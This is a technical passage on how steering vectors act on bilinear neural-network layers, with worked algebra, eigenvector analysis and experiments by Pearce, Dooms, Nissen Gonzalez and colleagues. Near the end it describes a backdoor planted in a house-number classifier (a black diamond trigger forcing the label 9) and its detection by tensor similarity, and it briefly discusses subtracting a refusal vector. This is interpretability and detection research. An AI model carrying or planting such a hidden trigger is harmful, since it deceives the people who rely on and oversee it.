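B(h + αv) = B(h) + αD(Lh ⊙ Rv + Lv ⊙ Rh) + α²D(Lv ⊙ Rv).

The first term is the unsteered output. The last is α²B(v), where B(v) is the layer's output when v is its only input, so it needs only the weights and v. The middle term combines v with h. Once we have chosen v, it is a fixed matrix times h:

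M = D(diag(Rv)L + diag(Lv)R),

where diag(…) is a matrix with the vector's entries along its diagonal. Three vectors, B(h), Mh and B(v), therefore determine the output at every strength.

For example, take h = (1, 1) and v = (1, 0). Let L have rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), let R have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and let D = (1, 1), so that the output is the sum of two units. Then

Lh = (1, 1), Rh = (2, 0), Lv = (1, 0), Rv = (1, 1).

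The unsteered output is 1·2 + 1·0 = 2. The coefficient of α is (1·1 + 1·2) + (1·1 + 0·0) = 4, and the coefficient of α² is 1·1 + 0·1 = 1. The output is therefore 2 + 4α + α², which is 7 at α = 1. Running the layer directly on (2, 1) also gives 2·3 + 1·1 = 7.

Someone without access to the weights could find the same quadratic from three runs. The outputs at α = −1, 0 and 1 are −1, 2 and 7. Half the difference between the outer two is the linear coefficient, 4, and their average minus the middle one is the quadratic coefficient, 1. The output is therefore 2 + 4α + α², which is exactly 142 at α = 10. In a ReLU layer, three runs near the starting point could miss a unit that switches at α = 5.

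In this example M = (2, 2), so the middle term is 2h₁ + 2h₂. The table shows the same v added to three starting points.

| Starting point h | Output at strength α | At α = 1 | At α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 + 4α + α² | 7 | 34 |
| (1, 2) | 1 + 6α + α² | 8 | 41 |
| (1, −3) | −14 − 4α + α² | −17 | −14 |

From the third starting point, steering first lowers the output and then raises it. A bilinear layer can therefore respond to one vector in opposite ways on different prompts, as a ReLU network can.

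The linear forecast's error, however, is α²B(v), which doesn't depend on h, so it is the same for all three starting points. At α = 3, the forecast is too low by 9 in every row, so the same correction works for every prompt. In a ReLU layer, the correction differs between prompts because different units switch.

The average effect of steering on the layer's output is also easy to compute. The middle term is linear in h, so its average over many prompts is M times their average activation. We therefore need only the weights, v and that average activation. The effect differs between prompts only because of the middle term.

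The quadratic term is the same for α and −α. At low strength, subtracting v still reverses the effect of adding it, but at high strength both push the output in the direction of B(v). For example, starting from (1, 1), where the unsteered output is 2, adding 10v gives 142 and subtracting 10v gives 62. Someone who subtracts a refusal vector to make a model refuse less could therefore get the opposite effect from such a layer by subtracting too much.

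Biases add another term that we can compute in advance. If the layer is D((Lx + b) ⊙ (Rx + c)), the effect of steering also includes αD(c ⊙ Lv + b ⊙ Rv), which does change sign with α.

### The tensor and its eigenvectors

A third-order tensor is an array of numbers with three indices, where a matrix has two. For a bilinear layer, the entry

B_aij = sum over units k of D_ak L_ki R_kj

is the weight with which the product of inputs i and j contributes to output a. With 4,096 inputs and outputs, the tensor has about 69 billion entries. With 11,008 units, the three matrices L, R and D together have about 135 million, so in practice one works with the matrices and computes only the parts of the tensor that one needs.

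Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, choose a direction u in the output, such as the one that raises the score of a particular class. Combining the tensor's slices for the different outputs, with the entries of u as weights, gives a single matrix Q, the interaction matrix. The output along u is then

u·B(x) = xᵀQx = sum of Q_ij x_i x_j over all pairs of inputs.

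Since x_i x_j equals x_j x_i, only the sum Q_ij + Q_ji matters, and we can make Q symmetric without changing the output. In these terms, the steering expansion is

u·B(h + αv) = hᵀQh + 2α vᵀQh + α² vᵀQv.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues note in *Weight-based interpretability* that a layer with an activation function has no such matrix, because how its features interact depends on the input.

A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses. Let e₁, e₂ and so on be eigenvectors of length 1, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The output along u becomes a weighted sum of squares:

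u·B(x) = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

The example layer has a single output, h₁² + 2h₁h₂ − h₂². Its Q has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues of about 1.41 and −1.41. The eigenvector for 1.41 is (0.92, 0.38), and the eigenvector for −1.41 is (−0.38, 0.92). At h = (1, 1), the two terms are 2.41 and −0.41, which add up to 2.

Steering along one eigenvector changes only that eigenvector's term. With v = eᵢ, the output changes by

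λᵢ(2α eᵢ·h + α²).

Suppose we want to raise the example's output from h = (1, 1) by adding α times a vector of length 1. The slope at h is steepest along (1, 0), which raises the output by 4α + α². The first eigenvector raises it by about 3.70α + 1.41α², which is more once α exceeds 0.74. The best direction therefore depends on the size of the step, and we can compute it from Q and h.

### Reading image classifiers from their weights

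Pearce and colleagues tested the method on classifiers with one bilinear layer, trained on MNIST and on images of clothing. For each class, they computed Q and displayed its eigenvectors as images. The leading eigenvectors resembled the digit or one of its strokes for digit classes, and showed edges, such as the gap between trouser legs, for clothing classes.

Only a few eigenvectors are needed for accurate classification. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports that keeping only 10 eigenvectors per digit in a classifier with 300 dimensions reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The top eigenvectors were also similar across separately trained models of the same size, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 in the 2025 experiments.

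In another test, Pearce and colleagues gave the classifier a known task, which was to detect whether an image resembled one particular handwritten 1 or its negative. The decomposition gave one large eigenvalue, 0.19, and the next largest had a magnitude of only 0.04. The eigenvector for the large eigenvalue matched the target image, so the weights were enough to recover the rule.

A single eigenvector can be a misleading guide to what the layer detects. Because eᵢ·x is squared, large positive and large negative values both raise the output if λᵢ is positive. In the 2024 classifier, the positive part of one eigenvector for the digit 1 matched 1s with one slant, and its negative part matched 1s with another slant. Steering far enough along it in either direction would raise the score for 1. The strongest positive eigenvector for the same digit responded most to images of 4s, and a negative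 eigenvector that detects horizontal lines probably cancelled that response.

### Steering an image with a mask built from weights

The closest thing to a steering vector designed from weights is a set of adversarial masks in the 2025 paper. A mask is a pattern added to an image to make the classifier give a chosen wrong answer. Pearce and colleagues built their masks without any training or running the model, and they compare the effect to steering applied to the input instead of the model's internal activations.

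Adding an eigenvector for the digit 3 could also raise the scores of other digits, because eigenvectors for different digits overlap, although those for the same digit are perpendicular to each other. The team therefore took a set of ten leading positive eigenvectors and computed its pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse. This gives one mask for each eigenvector, and the mask for a 3 doesn't look like a 3. Each mask has a dot product of 1 with its own eigenvector and 0 with the others in the set, so adding it doesn't change the other eigenvectors' terms.

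They averaged the results over masks for the top three eigenvectors. These masks reduced accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and the classifier labelled more images as the target digit. This worked even though the team had trained the model on noisy images, which should make it less sensitive to small patterns. In a model trained without noise, the eigenvectors also put weight on pixels near the edge of the image. A mask limited to edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images also caused errors.

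The result supports designing a vector from weights, but predicting the vector's effect still requires knowing the input. Adding a mask of strength α along eigenvector e changes that eigenvector's term in the target digit's score from λ(e·x)² to λ(e·x + α)². For an image with e·x = −0.5, a mask of strength 0.8 reduces the square from 0.25 to 0.09, and only a strength above 1 would increase it. The masks can also change terms outside the chosen set, including those with negative eigenvalues. Pearce and colleagues measured how often the masks caused errors on average, but didn't compare the effect on each image with a prediction. The classifier had only one bilinear layer and no attention.

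### Interactions in small language models

In language models, the eigenvectors show why the middle term of the expansion matters. Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer bilinear transformer of about 33 million parameters on simple children's stories. They used sparse autoencoders to find features before and after a bilinear layer, and computed how pairs of input features interact.

One output feature in the fourth layer raises the scores of positive words such as "good" after a negation such as "not". Its strongest interactions are between negation features and features for negative sentiment, and each kind of feature interacts very little with itself. The output feature activates only when both kinds are present. Two eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, are clearly larger in magnitude than the rest, and their eigenvectors alone predict the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.76 on inputs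 where it is active.

Suppose we steered this layer with a negation feature's direction, v. The feature's interaction with itself, vᵀQv, is close to zero, so v alone should have almost no effect. The effect would come from 2α vᵀQh, which would be large when the text already contained negative sentiment. We can work out from the weights which features v would interact with, but we need h to know whether a prompt contains them.

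The 2024 work has a second example, from a one-layer language model trained on the same kind of stories. A strong negative eigenvector lowers the score of "swim" when the context already contains words related to swimming. Pearce and colleagues think it cancels a simpler prediction that other parts of the model have already made. A steering vector built from texts about swimming could point partly along this eigenvector. If it did, its quadratic term at high strength would lower the score of "swim" whether we added or subtracted the vector, unless other terms outweighed it.

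A few eigenvectors were enough to approximate the activations of most features that Pearce and colleagues studied in three bilinear transformers. With one eigenvector, the correlation between the approximation and a feature's activation averaged about 0.65. With two, it was more than 0.75 for most features. But the result depends on the autoencoder's training time. In a separate test with two eigenvectors, training the autoencoder for 16 times as many steps raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error hardly changed. The features also come from data, so in language models this analysis doesn't rely on weights alone.

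### Scaling an activation is different from adding a vector

A stronger claim about steering came up in an online discussion of transformers made entirely of bilinear parts. A reader suggested that such models are scale-invariant, so a longer steering vector would activate the same pathways as a shorter one, and its effects would be more predictable. Multiplying a bilinear layer's whole input by a number a does keep every unit's share of the output the same:

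B(ax) = a²B(x).

The reader later withdrew the claim because adding a vector to an activation changes its direction as well as its length. In the example layer, the two units contribute 2 and 0 at h = (1, 1). Doubling h gives 8 and 0, so the first unit still supplies the whole output. Adding v instead gives 6 and 1. Increasing α also changes the balance between the terms, because doubling α doubles the middle term and quadruples the last.

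Even the scaling rule holds only for a stack of layers without biases or a residual stream. With a residual stream, the output is x + B(x), and doubling x doubles the first term but quadruples the second.

Two advantages of bilinear layers over ReLU layers remained after the discussion. First, they respond smoothly to steering, because no gate opens or closes. Second, as the researcher who had trained the models pointed out, the effect of steering splits into separate terms. The weights are enough to compute how a steering vector interacts with itself, or with any known direction that an earlier layer writes. Computing how it interacts with the input token also requires the prompt. The reader agreed that the effect can't be separated this way with ReLU, since one doesn't know in advance which gates will flip.

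### Several layers

Each further bilinear layer can double the degree of the polynomial, so after k layers it can be as high as 2^k. If a second layer squares the output of the example layer, the result is

(2 + 4α + α²)² = 4 + 16α + 20α² + 8α³ + α⁴.

At α = 1, the true output is 49 and the linear forecast is 20. Only the last coefficient can be computed from the weights and v alone; the others also depend on h. In a pure stack of k layers, only one coefficient out of 2^k can be computed without a prompt, so the computable share of the response shrinks quickly as k grows. With 24 layers, the degree can reach about 16.8 million.

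We can make a useful forecast without all the coefficients. For a given prompt, we can carry only the constant, linear and quadratic terms from layer to layer and drop the higher powers. In the two-layer example this gives 4 + 16α + 20α². At α = 0.1 the quadratic forecast is 5.80, compared with a true value of 5.81 and a linear forecast of 5.60. At α = 1 it is 40, still well short of the true value of 49.

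A smooth response can also be steep. The slope of the single example layer is 4 + 2α, which grows without limit as α increases. A ReLU network's slope is bounded because the network has finitely many regions, each with a fixed slope. A polynomial of high degree can stay nearly flat over a long range and then rise sharply, so bilinear models could have activation plateaus too, but none of the plateau experiments described earlier used bilinear models.

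The number of eigenvectors also becomes unmanageable with depth. In 2024, Pearce and colleagues decomposed a two-layer classifier by treating each eigenvector of the second layer as an output direction for the first. With 300 dimensions, each digit can have up to 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors, and a third layer would raise that limit to 27 million. They don't expect the method to scale to large models without improvements.

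### Normalisation and attention

Normalisation breaks the polynomial form, but the result is still simple for one layer. We can absorb RMSNorm's learned constants into L and R. The bilinear layer multiplies two normalised inputs together, so the square root in RMSNorm's divisor disappears:

B(RMSNorm(h + αv)) = B(h + αv) / (mean of the squared entries of h + αv).

This is one quadratic divided by another. In the example it is (2 + 4α + α²)/(1 + α + α²/2), which starts at 2, peaks at about 2.83 near α = 1.4, and falls back towards 2. With normalisation, the response no longer grows without limit, but it still depends only on the same three vectors and the lengths and dot product of h and v.

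Softmax attention contains exponentials, which no polynomial reproduces exactly. Bilinear attention replaces the softmax with the entry-by-entry product of two sets of attention scores, each computed from its own queries and keys. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a polynomial of degree 5 in the activations, with one factor from each of two queries, two keys and one value.

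The degree in α depends on which tokens we steer. If we steer only an earlier token, its two keys and its value change, and its contribution to a later token is a cubic in α. If we steer every token, the degree can reach 5. A second attention layer multiplies the degrees, giving up to 25. Unlike softmax weights, the products used as attention weights here can be negative and don't have to sum to 1.

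Bilinear attention can also take less computation for long texts. Softmax attention needs computation proportional to the square of the text's length. In bilinear attention, the multiplications can be reordered so that the computation is proportional to the length times the cube of the head's dimension. With 128 dimensions per head, bilinear attention takes less computation beyond about 16,000 tokens, but it can express fewer attention patterns than softmax.

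### Comparing whole networks without building the tensor

The full tensor of a deep bilinear network is far too large to store, but some quantities that depend on it can be computed without storing it. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues developed one of these, tensor similarity, which measures how alike two networks are as functions. It is the cosine similarity between their weight tensors, corrected for the fact that different weights can compute the same function. It equals 1 only if one network's output is a positive multiple of the other's for every input. In the version they recommend, it also reflects how well the two outputs agree on average over normally distributed inputs.

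The calculation goes through the networks layer by layer. Each pair of bilinear layers requires four small groups of matrix products, two entry-by-entry products and a final multiplication. The next step starts from the resulting matrix, which summarises everything up to that layer. The work therefore grows with the number of layers, while the degree of the polynomial grows exponentially.

One experiment shows what access to the whole function can reveal. The researchers trained a one-layer classifier on photographs of house numbers, then added a backdoor meant to make it label any image with a small black diamond as a 9. The backdoor worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary test images remained at 81%. They compared versions of the classifier saved before and after adding the backdoor, measuring how much more similar the versions were within each group than between the groups.

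| Measure of similarity | Separation between versions before and after the backdoor |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Direct comparison of weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond showed the change most clearly, but this comparison requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity detected the change without any images and traced it to the correct output.

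The same calculation could apply to steering, though Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues did not try this. Adding αv to a bilinear layer's input has the same effect as adding biases αLv and αRv to the layer, so the steered network is of the same kind as the original. Tensor similarity between the original and steered networks would measure how much v changes the whole function, without running any prompts. It would not predict the effect on a particular h, and it would average over normally distributed inputs, whereas real activations are not normally distributed.

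Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also tested a language model with two layers of bilinear attention, no MLP blocks and about 2.9 million parameters. To keep it polynomial, they replaced the usual normalisation with a single division before the output, using a divisor computed from the first token. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so steering later tokens leaves this divisor unchanged, and the token scores remain exact polynomials in α. But the model is tiny, and the experiments are better at detecting changes in a network than at identifying the components responsible. The researchers name the restriction to polynomial models as the main limitation, since it excludes most leading architectures.

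### What bilinear models cost in performance

Replacing SwiGLU with a bilinear layer worsens performance only slightly at the sizes tested so far. As Pearce and colleagues report, Noam Shazeer found in 2020 that bilinear layers did better than ReLU layers in transformers and almost as well as SwiGLU. Their own comparison used six-layer models of about 30 million parameters, trained on children's stories. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 for the bilinear model and 1.321 for SwiGLU. SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes to match the bilinear model's loss. After the same training time, the loss was 1.337 for the bilinear model and 1.336 for SwiGLU.

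A 2026 experiment also replaced the attention with a bilinear version. It compared four models of about 500 million parameters, trained on web text until they reached the same loss. Bilinear and SwiGLU layers performed about equally well. The model with both bilinear layers and bilinear attention needed about 4% more batches of data than the standard model to reach that loss.

The researcher who ran it put the true difference anywhere between 15% worse and 10% better, for several reasons:

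- The comparison assumed equal speed per training step, although softmax attention actually ran much faster because optimised code exists for it.
- Bilinear attention added about 10% more parameters.
- Smaller bilinear models did much worse than standard ones, possibly because the training settings had been tuned for softmax models of that size.

The 500-million-parameter models also normalised their activations, queries and keys, so their response to steering isn't an exact polynomial. The performance results come from these models, and the fully polynomial language model was far smaller.

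### Converting an existing model

One can also turn a SwiGLU model into a bilinear one by further training. The swish function has a version with an adjustable steepness β:

swish_β(z) = z / (1 + e^(−βz)).

At β = 1 this is the usual swish. At β = 0 it is z/2, which is linear, so the layer becomes bilinear apart from a factor of 1/2 that the weights can absorb. Training can lower β gradually while the other weights adjust.

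Pearce and colleagues did this with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. In their 2024 experiment, the loss after about 105 million tokens was the same whether they set β to 0 immediately or lowered it gradually. In 2025 they lowered β over 120 million tokens and trained for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher (about 5% higher perplexity) than that of a copy that kept its swish and received the same extra training. The gap was still shrinking when training ended.

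The conversion used only about 0.01% as much data as the original training, so it might make it possible to test the steering expansion in a working language model with little extra training. A forecast from the new weights would apply to the converted model, and only approximately to the original. It would also cover only one MLP block at a time, because the conversion leaves softmax attention and normalisation in place.
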